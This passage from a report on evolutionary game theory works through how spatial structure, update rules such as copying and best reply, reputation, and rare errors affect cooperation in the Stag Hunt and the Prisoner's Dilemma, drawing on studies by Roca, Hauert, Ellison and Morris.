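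Simulations with many more strategies show the same weakness. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012) allowed every strategy that a finite automaton, a simple machine with a limited number of internal states, can carry out. Populations kept switching between cooperation and defection, and defection was much more common, because harmless mutants repeatedly made it possible for exploiters to invade. A small amount of assortment, meaning that players meet their own kind more often than by chance, restored high cooperation. Clusters on a grid provide assortment, so the objection is weaker for neighbours than for strangers.

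The running Prisoner's Dilemma is also a borderline case. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives her partner 2, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is exactly two. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) report that unless mutation is fairly frequent, players who remember one round reach high cooperation only when this ratio is above two. At intermediate mutation rates, a ratio barely above one is enough.

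Grids have supported cooperation more in simulations with richer sets of strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grim, Mar and St Denis ran spatial simulations starting with all the fixed strategies that respond only to a partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat was the sole survivor in every run, although other endings were possible. In *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity* (2013), Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues combined a spatial population with one-round memory and found that cooperation took over even in severe Prisoner's Dilemmas.

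Trigger also needs a partner who stays and whom the player can recognise. Partners stay on a grid because neighbours never move. Recognition is harder, because a player with eight neighbours plays eight repeated games at once and must remember each history separately. If she punishes everyone for one neighbour's defection, her cooperating neighbours start punishing too, and defection spreads through the cluster. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, found that interference between simultaneous games calls for more forgiving strategies, and Trigger never forgives. In *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, tit-for-tat players lost their dominance as soon as they sometimes forgot what a partner had done.

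Reputation can have the same effect as repeated meetings. In Taylor and Nowak's reputation model, each pair meets once, and a cooperator recognises a defector by reputation with probability q and then defects too. If q is 0.6, the Prisoner's Dilemma in the running example becomes R = 2, S = 0.6, T = 1.8 and P = 1. Subtracting 0.6 from each payoff and multiplying by 2.5 again gives 3.5, 0, 3 and 1. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2018) concluded that reputation could not turn one kind of game into another, but its 2020 correction accepts that reputation works exactly as repetition does.

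### Colonies that breed apart

R can also rise without memory or recognition. In John Maynard Smith's haystack model, random pairs from a large population each start a colony in a haystack. A player's payoff is the number of her offspring, who inherit her strategy. Colony members pair up at random and play the same Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed number of generations. Then the haystacks come down, the colonies mix, and new random pairs start the next colonies.

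This amounts to a game between the two founders, in which each founder's payoff is the number of living descendants who share her strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works out four generations, counting the founders as the first, with the same payoffs as the running Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperating founders have 8 descendants each, because their line doubles three times. A defector paired with a cooperator has 3 offspring, each of whom then has 1, so he ends with 3 and the cooperator ends with none. Two defectors end with 1 each. Only R has changed, from 2 to 8. The tipping point is now one sixth, whereas with three generations R would be 4 and the tipping point one half.

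*Haystack PDs Become Stag Hunts*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sketches a proof that enough generations turn every Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. A colony of cooperators multiplies by R in each generation and a colony of defectors by P, so the cooperative colony grows larger. In a mixed colony, defectors outbreed cooperators until almost everyone defects, and the colony's growth rate falls towards P. Even if the founding defector does better at first, a colony that multiplies by R eventually overtakes his, so cooperating becomes the better choice against a cooperator. The lone cooperator's line grows at a rate close to S, which is below P, so defecting remains the better choice against a defector.

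Once payoffs compound, adding a constant to all of them can change the game. Skyrms's payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 2 are those of the running example plus 1. After three generations, a defector who exploits a cooperator has 10 descendants on average and a cooperator with a cooperating partner has 9, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. One generation later the numbers are 22 and 27, so the game is a Stag Hunt.

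Compounding may also explain why Taylor and Nowak reach a different result for competition between groups. In their model, groups split when they are full, and payoffs change the rate of reproduction only slightly. Whenever R + P equals T + S, as in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, either cooperation or defection is always the better choice in that model, so it never produces a Stag Hunt. The haystack model produces one because cooperators multiply among themselves for several generations before they meet defectors again.

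### Payoffs that change along with behaviour

In some models the payoffs evolve. The review *Coevolutionary games* (2009) describes one by Fort, in which players copy both a neighbour's strategy and payoffs. Most of the payoff tables disappeared, and when all the initial tables were social dilemmas, the Stag Hunt prevailed.

Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments*, gave every player a random payoff table with R + T = 4 and S + P = 2, because otherwise the table with the largest payoffs would win. Each pair played twice, once with each player's table. On a 50 by 50 grid where a fifth of the players cooperated at the start, Stag Hunts were the most common survivors, ahead of games in which cooperating is always better. Some Prisoner's Dilemmas also survived, but they disappeared when players with similar games started next to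 each other. In a well-mixed population, cooperation needed about half the players to start as cooperators.

The Stag Hunt's success there is not by itself evidence of cooperation. With those fixed sums, players surrounded by cooperators do best with a high R, players surrounded by defectors do best with a high P, and a Stag Hunt has both. So in the well-mixed runs it survived beside Prisoner's Dilemmas when few players cooperated at the start, and beside the always-cooperate games when many did.

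Without such fixed sums, evolving payoffs can undermine cooperation. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014), players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma evolved both their strategies and their payoffs. The benefits and costs of cooperation grew together, the dilemma became more acute, and defectors took over a population that had been cooperating.

Payoffs can also respond directly to the share of cooperators. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) blends two games in proportions that depend on that share, and the population can settle on a blend that is a different type of game from either. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) uses the ordinary payoff table when everyone cooperates and swaps the payoffs of cooperators and defectors when nobody does. In between, it uses a weighted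 average of the two tables. If x is the share of cooperators, this multiplies their ordinary advantage over defectors by 2x − 1, so its sign flips when x is below one half.

Their game is therefore a Stag Hunt only while more than half the population cooperates. Below that, each player does best by doing the opposite of their partner, so a few cooperators among defectors do well. With R = 3, T = 2.5, P = 2 and S = 1, the ordinary tipping point is two thirds, as in the running Stag Hunt. A well-mixed population that starts below it now settles with half its members cooperating, instead of falling into universal defection. With T = 4, which gives Skyrms's Prisoner's Dilemma, the population settles at half cooperators from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors.

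Chen and colleagues also ran both games on a 100 by 100 grid, where each player had four neighbours and was likely to copy those with higher payoffs. The Stag Hunt reached full cooperation from every starting share of cooperators they tried, while cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma settled at about 0.35. With these payoffs, the swapped table already makes universal defection unstable in a well-mixed population, although they credit the grid with abolishing it. The grid raises cooperation from 0.5 to 1 in the Stag Hunt and lowers it from 0.5 to about 0.35 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

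## Random starting populations across the whole range of payoffs

The calculations for blocks and fronts started from regular patterns and used only one rule, copying the best neighbour. Most simulated populations start as a random mixture, and real people may copy one another less mechanically. In 2008, Roca and colleagues ran the same large set of games under several copying rules and on several networks to find out which of these choices mattered.

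### A map of 1,681 games

If everyone has the same number of neighbours, adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying every payoff by a positive number changes nothing for players who copy the best neighbour or use proportional imitation. Roca and colleagues could therefore set R to 1 and P to 0 and describe each game by S and T alone. Subtracting P from a payoff and dividing by R − P converts it to this scale. This report's Stag Hunt then has S = −0.4 and T = 0.8, and its Prisoner's Dilemma has S = −1 and T = 2.

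S ran from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, which gives 41 values of each. When S is below 0, the game is a Stag Hunt if T is below 1 and a Prisoner's Dilemma if T is above 1. When S is above 0 and T is below 1, cooperation always gives the higher payoff. When S is above 0 and T is above 1, the game is Snowdrift, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of her partner.

The running Prisoner's Dilemma is in the corner of the map with the lowest S and the highest T, so no other game there is less favorable to cooperators. Raising R with the other three payoffs fixed moves the game in a straight line towards the point where S and T are both 0. It enters the Stag Hunt quarter at R = 3 and reaches the running Stag Hunt at R = 3.5.

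Each simulation had 10,000 players, half of them cooperators placed at random. In each round, every player played all its neighbours, and then all players revised their strategies at the same time. Roca and colleagues recorded the share of cooperators after 10,000 rounds, or its average over the last 1,000 rounds if neither strategy had taken over. They ran each game 100 times, each from a new random start.

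They used grids with four, six and eight neighbours, and then random networks where players had the same number of neighbours but could be linked to anyone. A player on a random network still meets the same few partners in every round. If cooperation does better on a grid than on the matching random network, the cause must be how the neighbours are arranged, because their number is the same.

The other baseline is a well-mixed population. If half of it cooperates at the start, cooperation wins when the tipping point is below one half, which on this map means T − S < 1. This condition holds in exactly half of the Stag Hunt quarter and nowhere in the Prisoner's Dilemma quarter.

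### One game gains under every rule

Four of the rules gave these results on the eight-neighbour grid:

| Rule | What a player does | Gain in the Stag Hunt | Gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| copying the best neighbour | takes the strategy of her highest-paid neighbour if it earned more than she did | almost full cooperation | substantial |
| proportional imitation | looks at one random neighbour and may copy it if it earned more | large | almost none |
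| multiple replicator rule | makes the same comparison with all her neighbours at once | large | almost none |
| Moran rule | picks a neighbour or herself, with a chance that rises with the payoff, and may pick a worse earner | small | almost none |

When players copied their best neighbour, the main border between full cooperation and full defection was the line T − S = 5/3. A straight front of cooperators advances only when T − S is below 5/3, which is true in 17/18 of the Stag Hunt quarter and 2/9 of the Prisoner's Dilemma quarter. T − S is 1.2 in this report's example Stag Hunt, below the border, and 3 in its example Prisoner's Dilemma, above it.

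Nowak and May's 1992 game lies at the edge of the Prisoner's Dilemma quarter, where S is 0 and a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector. In their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues compared rules along that edge and along a line of Snowdrift games. The grid stopped helping cooperators when T reached about 1.7 if players copied their best neighbour, and about 1.15 if they used proportional imitation. Nowak and May's result, which started this line of research, therefore came from a mild dilemma and the rule most favourable to cooperators.

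Roca, Sánchez and Cuesta (2012), in *Individual strategy update and emergence of cooperation in social networks*, followed two other lines across the map. For Stag Hunts they set T = r and S = −r, which makes the tipping point equal to r. For Prisoner's Dilemmas they set T = 1 + r and S = −r, so a defector earns r more than a cooperator against any partner. The running Prisoner's Dilemma is at the far end of this line, where r = 1. On the eight-neighbour grid, proportional imitation clearly raised cooperation in the Stag Hunts, though less than copying the best neighbour did. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas it helped only when r was small and defectors had little to gain.

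### A front where copying depends on chance

The running pair shows why the Prisoner's Dilemma loses its advantage when the update rule involves chance. At R = 2, a cooperator on a straight front earns 10 and the defector opposite earns 14. If players copy their best neighbour, the front still doesn't move, because the cooperator also has a sheltered cooperative neighbour who earns 16.

Under proportional imitation, that sheltered cooperator doesn't protect the cooperator on the front. The player on the front looks at one random neighbour. If she looks at a cooperator, she goes on cooperating, whatever that neighbour earned. If she looks at one of the three defectors, she copies him with probability 4/24, which is the difference between their payoffs divided by the largest difference possible with these payoffs and eight neighbours. Her chance of defecting in any round is therefore 3/8 ×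 4/24 = 1/16. The defector opposite can't switch to cooperation, because every cooperator he can see earns less than he does, so the cooperators' front can only retreat.

At R = 3.5 the front moves the other way. The front cooperator earns 17.5 and the defector earns 14, so the cooperator never copies the defector, while the defector has a chance of 3/8 × 3.5/28 = 3/64 of copying a cooperator. The two earn the same at R = 2.8. Defection starts to advance below that value and cooperation above it, whereas copying the best neighbour left a band of payoffs where the front stood still.

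This suggests that cooperators should also gain ground in the Prisoner's Dilemmas between R = 2.8 and R = 3. But Roca and colleagues found almost no gain in that quarter, because the front doesn't stay straight. Take R = 2.9. A defector on the front has a 1 in 128 chance of switching in a given round. If it does, it has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 8.7, while the defectors on either side now exploit four cooperators each and earn 16. The new cooperator's chance of returning to defection is about one in ten, roughly twelve times the chance that a defector on the straight front switches to cooperation.

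In the running Stag Hunt example, a pioneer appears with a chance of about 1 in 21, earns 10.5, and gives up with a chance of about 1 in 20. Each of the two defectors beside her joins her with about the same chance. The front advances but is ragged. Roca and colleagues also saw clusters grow much more slowly and with rougher edges than when players copy their best neighbour. Under that rule, a front that can advance moves one cell per round.

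### From lucky neighbourhoods to full cooperation

A random start has no long straight fronts, so clusters have to form first. Roca and colleagues give the example of a Stag Hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65. Its tipping point is 0.65, so a well-mixed population that starts half cooperative ends in universal defection. From the same start on the eight-neighbour grid, with proportional imitation, everyone ended up cooperating. In the first rounds, cooperators with few cooperating neighbours disappeared, while those with many survived in clusters that then spread.

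The running Stag Hunt example has nearly the same tipping point, 0.667. Its cooperators at the front also have a larger lead over the defectors opposite them, 1.4 in scaled payoffs compared with 1.1, so the same outcome is likely.

Cooperation starts to spread from players whose share of cooperating neighbors is, by chance, above the tipping point. They earn more than nearby defectors, who begin to copy them.

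The growth continues only if the new cooperators also have many cooperating neighbours. On the eight-neighbour grid, two adjacent players share four neighbours if they are side by side and two if they are diagonal, an average of three of each player's seven other neighbours. A defector who copies a successful cooperator therefore already has as neighbours several of the cooperators who made that player successful. In a large random network, the two would share almost no neighbours, and many of the new cooperator's neighbours would be defectors.

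In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a neighbourhood that happens to start with extra cooperators doesn't have this effect, because there is no tipping point to pass and the defectors beside a cluster gain from it too. In the Snowdrift game, extra cooperators make defection more attractive to the players around them, so young clusters fall apart, and under proportional imitation the grid lowers cooperation over most of that quarter.

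### Number of neighbours and triangles

Roca and colleagues found that random networks with proportional imitation gave only a weak gain in cooperation in the Stag Hunt, and the gain shrank as the number of neighbours rose from four to eight. On grids, the gain grew with the number of neighbours. The four-neighbour grid, which has a clustering coefficient of 0, gave about the same result as a random network. The grids with six and eight neighbours, which have coefficients of 0.4 and 0.43, gave much more cooperation.

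This resolved an older disagreement. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod had found that random networks supported cooperation as well as grids did, and concluded that cooperation depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly. Ifti and colleagues had concluded that clustering was essential. Cohen's group had used four-neighbour grids, which have no triangles and therefore no clustering, while Ifti's group had used eight-neighbour grids, which have both.

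Roca and colleagues also rewired links at random with a probability of 1%, which creates shortcuts across the grid but keeps most of the triangles. The final outcomes hardly changed, although the population reached them sooner. But a high clustering coefficient is not always enough for cooperation. Roca and colleagues mention that networks of tightly connected groups with only a few links between them behave like a four-neighbour grid. Cooperation needs triangles that overlap all the way across the network, because a cluster needs a path along which to grow.

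Copying the best neighbour also promotes cooperation in the Stag Hunt on random networks. Raducha and San Miguel (2022), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, tested random networks with a wide range of sizes and numbers of neighbours, starting from equal shares of the two strategies. Under proportional imitation, the risk-dominant strategy won whatever the number of neighbours, as it does in a well-mixed population. Under copying the best neighbour, the payoff-dominant strategy won, but only if players had fewer than a critical number of neighbours. If everyone is connected to everyone, all cooperators earn the same, so there are no cooperators with especially high payoffs from favourable neighbourhoods for others to copy.

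Unequal numbers of neighbours don't help stag hunters much. In a scale-free network, a few players have very many neighbours, and in the Snowdrift game these players become stable cooperators whom others copy. Roca and colleagues explain that this works only if S is above 0, so that even a defecting neighbour adds to a cooperator's payoff. In a Stag Hunt, each defecting neighbour lowers a cooperator's payoff. When players copied their best-scoring neighbour, cooperation in the Stag Hunt fell as the network became more unequal.

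### Starting share and strength of selection

Roca and colleagues also started populations with one third and two thirds cooperators. When players copied their best neighbour, the border between cooperation and defection on the map did not move. One small cluster that can grow, even a two-by-three rectangle, is enough to convert the population. A random start with one third cooperators contains about 27 such rectangles on a grid of 10,000 cells.

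Under proportional imitation, a wider range of Stag Hunts ended in cooperation when more players cooperated at the start. No small shape determines the outcome under this rule, because chance can destroy any of them. But at all three starting shares of cooperators, the grid produced more cooperation than a well-mixed population did.

To vary how much payoffs matter, they used the Fermi rule. A player looks at one random neighbour and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the neighbour earned and β is the strength of selection. Unlike proportional imitation, this rule sometimes makes players copy a neighbour who earned less. In the running Stag Hunt, the front cooperator's lead of 1.4 gives these probabilities when one of the two players looks at the other:

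| β | Defector copies cooperator | Cooperator copies defector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

At β = 10, the simulations gave about the same results as proportional imitation. As β fell, the grid had less effect and the outcomes came closer to those of a well-mixed population. When copying is nearly random, strategies drift away from the places where they earned their payoffs, and a cluster's high payoffs do little to help it grow.

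### The dispute over 48 generations

Hauert mapped the same kinds of games in 2002 and concluded that space could promote cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma for a small but important range of payoffs. He ran each population on a 51 by 51 grid for 24 generations, averaged the share of cooperators over the next 24, and repeated this ten times per game.

He stopped the runs after 24 generations because a strategy needs about 25 to spread across a grid of that size. The grid's limits should therefore not yet have affected the result, which should hold for larger grids too. He warned that populations near the border between cooperation and defection can take extremely long to settle, especially under rules that involve chance, and that his method tends to overstate the share of the rarer strategy.

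Roca and colleagues reject this reasoning. In many Stag Hunts, a few clusters have to grow until they fill the grid, so a run that ends before then hasn't reached its final state. They found that grids of this size need well over 1,000 rounds. In their view, a larger grid is the way to check whether grid size matters.

The front calculation supports them. If the fronts kept moving at their initial rates under proportional imitation, the front in the Stag Hunt example would advance only about two cells in 48 rounds. The front in the Prisoner's Dilemma example would retreat three, so a band of cooperators ten cells wide would still exist when Hauert stopped counting.

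Roca and colleagues also object that Hauert compared his grids only with well-mixed populations. That comparison mixes the effect of the grid's geometry with the effect of having a few fixed partners.

Hauert disagrees less with Roca and colleagues about the importance of the copying rule than it seems. In their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues write that Hauert defended the view that the effect of grids was almost independent of the update rule, but he was referring to whether players revise together or one at a time. He found that chance in the players' own rules had a much larger effect than this timing, and that on the four-neighbour grid cooperators could hardly persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma under the rule with the most chance.

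Hauert and Roca et al. disagree about the Stag Hunt. Hauert reports that under rules that involve chance, a grid makes the outcome depend less on the starting share of cooperators. Compared with a well-mixed population, the grid produced cooperation in more games when 20 per cent cooperated at the start, and in fewer when 80 per cent did. Roca et al. found that the grid increased cooperation at every starting share they tried. Their runs were long enough to settle, which counts in their favour, but they tried no starting share above two thirds and no S below −1, while Hauert went down to S = −5.

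On the scaled map, Skyrms's payoffs of 4, 3, 3 and 0 become S = −3 and T = 0, a point that is on Hauert's map but not on the other. The tipping point is 75 per cent, so a well-mixed population that starts with 80 per cent stag hunters ends up with everyone hunting stag. On an eight-neighbour grid, however, hare hunters on a straight front earn more than the stag hunters opposite. Under proportional imitation, only the stag hunters there can switch at first, so a large enough patch of hare hunters could spread. A grid may therefore hurt cooperation in Stag Hunts where a lone stag hunter loses a great deal, even if it helps in every Stag Hunt on the smaller map.

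### Revising together or one at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that all players in Nowak and May's 1992 simulations updated their strategies at the same moment. They argued that natural and social systems seldom have a common clock, and that people and organisms act at different times, on information that may be late or imperfect.

They took one of Nowak and May's games and placed a single defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators. When all players revised together, the defector set off the symmetrical, changing patterns that Nowak and May had reported. When players revised one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. Among players who revised one at a time using out-of-date scores, longer delays led to more cooperation.

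Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that the benefit of spatial structure held in a variety of other settings. Roca and colleagues later ran all their models with players revising all at once and one at a time. Under proportional imitation, the final outcomes were almost identical, and the populations took similar paths to reach them. Under copying the best neighbour, the important differences were mostly in Snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3, where they place Huberman and Glance's game. Hauert also found little difference between the two ways, although revising one at a time tended to lower cooperation.

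The Stag Hunt does not share the weakness that Huberman and Glance found in the game they studied. In the running Stag Hunt example, a lone defector among players who copy their best neighbour converts nobody and starts cooperating as soon as his turn comes, whatever order the players revise in.

### Clusters that join up and payoffs that change

*Cooperation percolation in spatial evolutionary games* (2019) examines how separate clusters of cooperators join into one. On square grids, a cluster spanning the whole grid appeared once the starting share of cooperators passed a threshold, and the change was gradual in the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game. Random networks had two thresholds. At one, the largest cluster began to grow gradually from almost nothing, and at the other it jumped from small to very large.

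Szolnoki and Perc (2019), in *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*, changed the payoffs while the clusters were growing by switching all players back and forth between two games. In one game, with T = 0.9 and S = 0.1, cooperation always pays better. In one example, the other game was a harsh Stag Hunt with T = 0.92 and S = −0.5, which has a tipping point of 0.86. On a four-neighbour grid, faster alternation led to more cooperation.

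Slow alternation hurts cooperators because their clusters shrink faster in the bad periods than they grow in the good ones. Defectors spread quickly, while cooperators need compact clusters with smooth edges. In a simulation with slow alternation, a broad strip of cooperators narrowed over several cycles because it never regained all the ground it had lost. Fast alternation gives defectors less time to use their greater speed. Cooperators also did better on the grid than on random networks with four neighbours per player, where irregular links made compact clusters harder to form and gave defectors shortcuts into them.

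## Neighbours who choose the best reply: a ring on which defection spreads

In every Stag Hunt so far where a cluster of cooperators took over, players copied neighbours who had earned more. Players who choose the best reply ignore their neighbours' earnings, so a defector beside a cluster doesn't react to the high payoffs inside it, and the cluster loses the advantage it had under copying.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied a large population of players who choose best replies in a coordination game such as the Stag Hunt, but occasionally experiment with the other strategy. He compared a population in which anyone can meet anyone with one in which players meet only a few neighbours, as on a ring.

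### Two defectors on a ring

In the Stag Hunt in the running example, a player on a ring defects if even one neighbour defects. With one defecting neighbour, she earns 4 by defecting and 3.5 by cooperating. She cooperates if both neighbours do, since that earns her 7 instead of 6.

Suppose everyone on a ring of 100 players cooperates until two adjacent players defect by mistake. Each has a defecting neighbour, so both keep defecting. The cooperators on either side now have a defecting neighbour too, so they switch to defecting. If everyone revises their choice at once, the run of defectors grows by two players a round and covers the ring after 49 rounds. On a ring of defectors, two adjacent cooperators both switch to defecting in the first round, and a longer run of cooperators shrinks from both ends.

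If players revise one at a time in random order, a single mistaken defection spreads to the whole ring two times out of three. The lone defector goes back to cooperating if he revises before either of his neighbours. If a neighbour revises first, she sees a defector beside her and defects too, and defection then spreads from the pair to everyone else.

In a well-mixed population of 100, each player compares the two strategies against the other 99. If 33 players defect by mistake in the same round, the remaining cooperators do equally well with either strategy, and if 34 or more do, defecting is better. If each player errs in one round out of 100 on average, the chance that 33 or more err in the same round is less than one in 10^39. On a ring of the same size, at least one player errs in about 63 rounds out of 100, and two neighbours err together in about one round out of 100.

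*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010), a survey of this literature, shows how the waiting time depends on the error rate. If ε is the chance that a player errs, the expected wait until defection takes over grows like 1/ε on the ring and like 1/ε^33 in the well-mixed population of 100. Halving the error rate doubles the wait on the ring and multiplies the wait in the well-mixed population by more than eight billion. With 1,000 players, defection would need 333 simultaneous errors to take over a well-mixed population but still only one on a ring.

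### Which state survives rare errors

Errors also happen among defectors, so neither state is permanent. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, asked where a finite population spends its time if errors never stop but become extremely rare. Without errors, the population stays forever in universal cooperation or universal defection, whichever it reaches first. With errors, it occasionally jumps from one to the other, and how often each jump happens depends on how many simultaneous errors it needs.

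In the well-mixed population of 100, leaving cooperation takes 33 errors and leaving defection takes 66. Each extra error needed multiplies the chance of a jump by roughly ε. As ε falls, jumps out of defection become rarer compared with jumps into it, and the share of time spent in universal defection approaches one.

With a tipping point of x*, the population leaves universal cooperation only if at least a share 1 − x* of its members err, and leaves universal defection only if at least a share x* err. It therefore ends up cooperating only if x* is below one half, which is also the condition for cooperation to be risk-dominant. The reward for cooperating matters only through its effect on x*. With R = 3.9, the payoff from mutual cooperation is almost four times that from mutual defection, but the tipping point is 0.53 and defection still wins.

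In the original model of Kandori and colleagues, players switch to whichever strategy has earned more on average, a form of copying. Best reply gives the same result in a large population. In another model from 1993, by Peyton Young, players from different groups, such as buyers and sellers, meet and reply to a small sample of past play. Young's model also selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

The ring also ends up at universal defection, though having neighbours changes how fast it gets there. Any two adjacent defectors who survive a burst of errors will rebuild universal defection, so ending it requires enough errors to break up every pair. On a ring of 100, that takes at least 50 errors at once, whereas one error is enough to leave universal cooperation.

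The long-run result matters in practice only if play reaches it soon enough. Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in a large well-mixed population, because the errors needed to change how people play almost never happen together. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's paper gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient but which so many use that individual experiments will not displace it within any reasonable time. Stag hunting is just as secure in a large well-mixed population, but it soon collapses on a ring. Skyrms took this as bad news for cooperation in small groups, where a social contract could give way to the state of nature "with great rapidity".

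### How much depends on the errors

Bergin and Lipman pointed out that the well-mixed result depends on how errors occur. Weidenholzer gives an example with 101 players, in which it takes 40 errors to leave the payoff-dominant equilibrium and 60 to leave the risk-dominant one. Suppose that players err with probability ε in the risk-dominant equilibrium but only ε² in the payoff-dominant one, perhaps because contented people experiment less. Leaving the payoff-dominant equilibrium is then as unlikely as 80 errors of probability ε, compared with 60 for leaving the risk-dominant one, so the population spends most of its time in the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

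On a large ring, the prediction of defection survives this change. When each player has two neighbours, leaving universal cooperation still takes one error, which now counts as two, while the number needed to leave universal defection grows with the ring. The contagion that spreads defection quickly therefore also makes the prediction more reliable, which counts against cooperation in the running Stag Hunt example.

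A cost of changing strategy could stop defection from spreading. A cooperator between a cooperator and a defector gains only 0.5 by switching to defection, so she keeps cooperating if switching costs more than that. *Local Interactions under Switching Costs* adds such costs to Ellison's ring and examines when they select a strategy that is neither payoff-dominant nor risk-dominant.

### A block that grows by copying and shrinks by best reply

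On an eight-neighbour grid, a cooperator on a straight front earns 17.5 and would earn 18 by defecting. The defector opposite earns 14 and would earn 10.5 by cooperating. The cooperator therefore switches and the defector does not, so the cooperators' front retreats by one row per round, whereas under copying it advanced.

A three-by-three block of cooperators grows to 21 cooperators in one round when players copy their neighbours, but it disappears in two rounds when they choose the best reply. Its eight outer members each have at most five cooperating neighbours and would need six to cooperate, so all of them defect. The centre player then has no cooperating neighbours and defects in the next round. Larger squares lose their outer layer every round, and a 21-by-21 block is gone after eleven rounds.

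No other shape does better. In any finite cluster, the leftmost player in the top row has at most one cooperating neighbour beside her and three below, so she defects.

Defection needs far less to spread. A player defects if at least three of her eight neighbours do, and each member of a two-by-three rectangle of defectors has at least three defecting neighbours, so the rectangle is stable. The players facing the middles of its long sides also have three defecting neighbours, so they defect too. The cluster grows to 8 and then to 12 defectors, and eventually covers the grid. Under copying, cooperation likewise spread from a two-by-three rectangle of cooperators until it covered the grid.

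If players revise one at a time, three errors in an L shape can set this off. The player in the missing corner of the L sees three defectors. If she revises before any of them does, she defects too, and the four form a two-by-two square that never dissolves by itself. One more error beside the square can then make it grow. The number of errors needed doesn't depend on the size of the grid, so cooperation is no safer on a larger one.

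### Morris's contagion threshold

In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) defined a measure that applies to any network, not just rings and grids. Morris considers an infinite population in which everyone has a limited number of neighbours, and a strategy that is a player's best reply when at least a share q of her neighbours use it. The network's contagion threshold is the largest q at which the strategy can spread from some finite group to everyone by best reply alone.

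The threshold is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on the four-neighbour grid and 3/8 on the eight-neighbour grid. It rises to 5/12 if players on a square grid also meet everyone two steps away, and to 7/16 if they meet everyone up to three steps away. It approaches 1/2 as the neighbourhoods grow.

In the running Stag Hunt, defection is the best reply when at least a third of a player's neighbours defect. One third is below the thresholds for the line and the eight-neighbour grid, so defection spreads on both. It doesn't spread on the four-neighbour grid, because a cooperator on a straight front there has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, and earns 10.5 by cooperating but would earn 10 by defecting.

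Cooperation requires two thirds of a player's neighbours to cooperate, which is above the threshold of every network, since Morris proved that no threshold exceeds 1/2. The proof counts links between players who have adopted a strategy and players who haven't. If adoption requires more than half of a player's neighbours to have adopted, each new adopter has more links to adopters than to non-adopters, so her switch lowers the count. The count is finite at the start, so the spread has to stop. Under best reply, a finite group of stag hunters therefore cannot convert an infinite population on any network unless stag hunting is risk-dominant or exactly tied with hare hunting.

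With T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the thresholds translate into values of R:

| Network | Defection spreads from a finite group | Neither strategy does | Cooperation spreads from a finite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| line or long ring | R below 4 | | R above 4 |
| four-neighbour grid | R below 3.33 | R from 3.33 to 6 | R above 6 |
| eight-neighbour grid | R below 3.6 | R from 3.6 to 4.67 | R above 4.67 |

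The running game, at R = 3.5, is only just inside the range where defection spreads on the eight-neighbour grid. But for every R between 2.8 and 3.6, a straight front of cooperators on this grid advances if players copy their best neighbour and retreats if they choose best replies.

Even where the front stands still, cooperators have only limited protection from defectors. On the four-neighbour grid, two defectors who touch diagonally can convert the two players between them, forming a stable square. One more error beside the square can then convert a whole row. Defectors therefore gain ground through single errors, whereas a rectangle of cooperators loses its corners and dissolves. Ellison later proved that the risk-dominant strategy wins in the long run on this grid, after a wait that grows like 1/ε² whatever the grid's size. Leaving universal defection on a 100 by 100 grid takes at least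 100 errors. A result by Lee and Valentinyi also suggests that a small share of defectors placed at random would take over without any further errors.

Tight groups protect cooperators better. In one of Morris's examples, people live in small regions arranged in a line. Each person plays everyone else in their region and one person in each of the two neighbouring regions. With three people per region, two adjacent regions of stag hunters can't convert anyone outside, but they can hold out for ever among hare hunters because three of each member's four neighbours hunt stag.

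### Slow centres and partners who can leave

If cooperation is risk-dominant, it spreads around the ring. With R = 4.5, a player between a cooperator and a defector earns 4.5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so two adjacent cooperators take over the ring. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this happens when games last more than three rounds on average.

Skyrms adapts an example by Matthew Jackson and Alison Watts to describe a network that gives stag hunting a chance even when it isn't risk-dominant. A central figure, the Huntsman, plays with everyone else, and the others play only with him. They all choose the best reply to the previous round and sometimes make mistakes, but the Huntsman revises his choice much less often than the others.

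Each of the others has only the Huntsman as a partner, so her best reply is to do whatever he did. If everyone hunts hare and the Huntsman switches to stag by accident, the others follow him in the next round. By the time he revises, all his partners hunt stag and he has no reason to go back. An accidental switch to hare spreads just as easily. Because a single error can move the group in either direction, the tipping point has no influence, and the group spends about half its time hunting stag.

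The even split depends on the Huntsman revising slowly. If he revised at once, he would respond to a crowd still hunting hare by abandoning the stag. According to Skyrms, stag hunting would then take up a smaller but not negligible share of the time.

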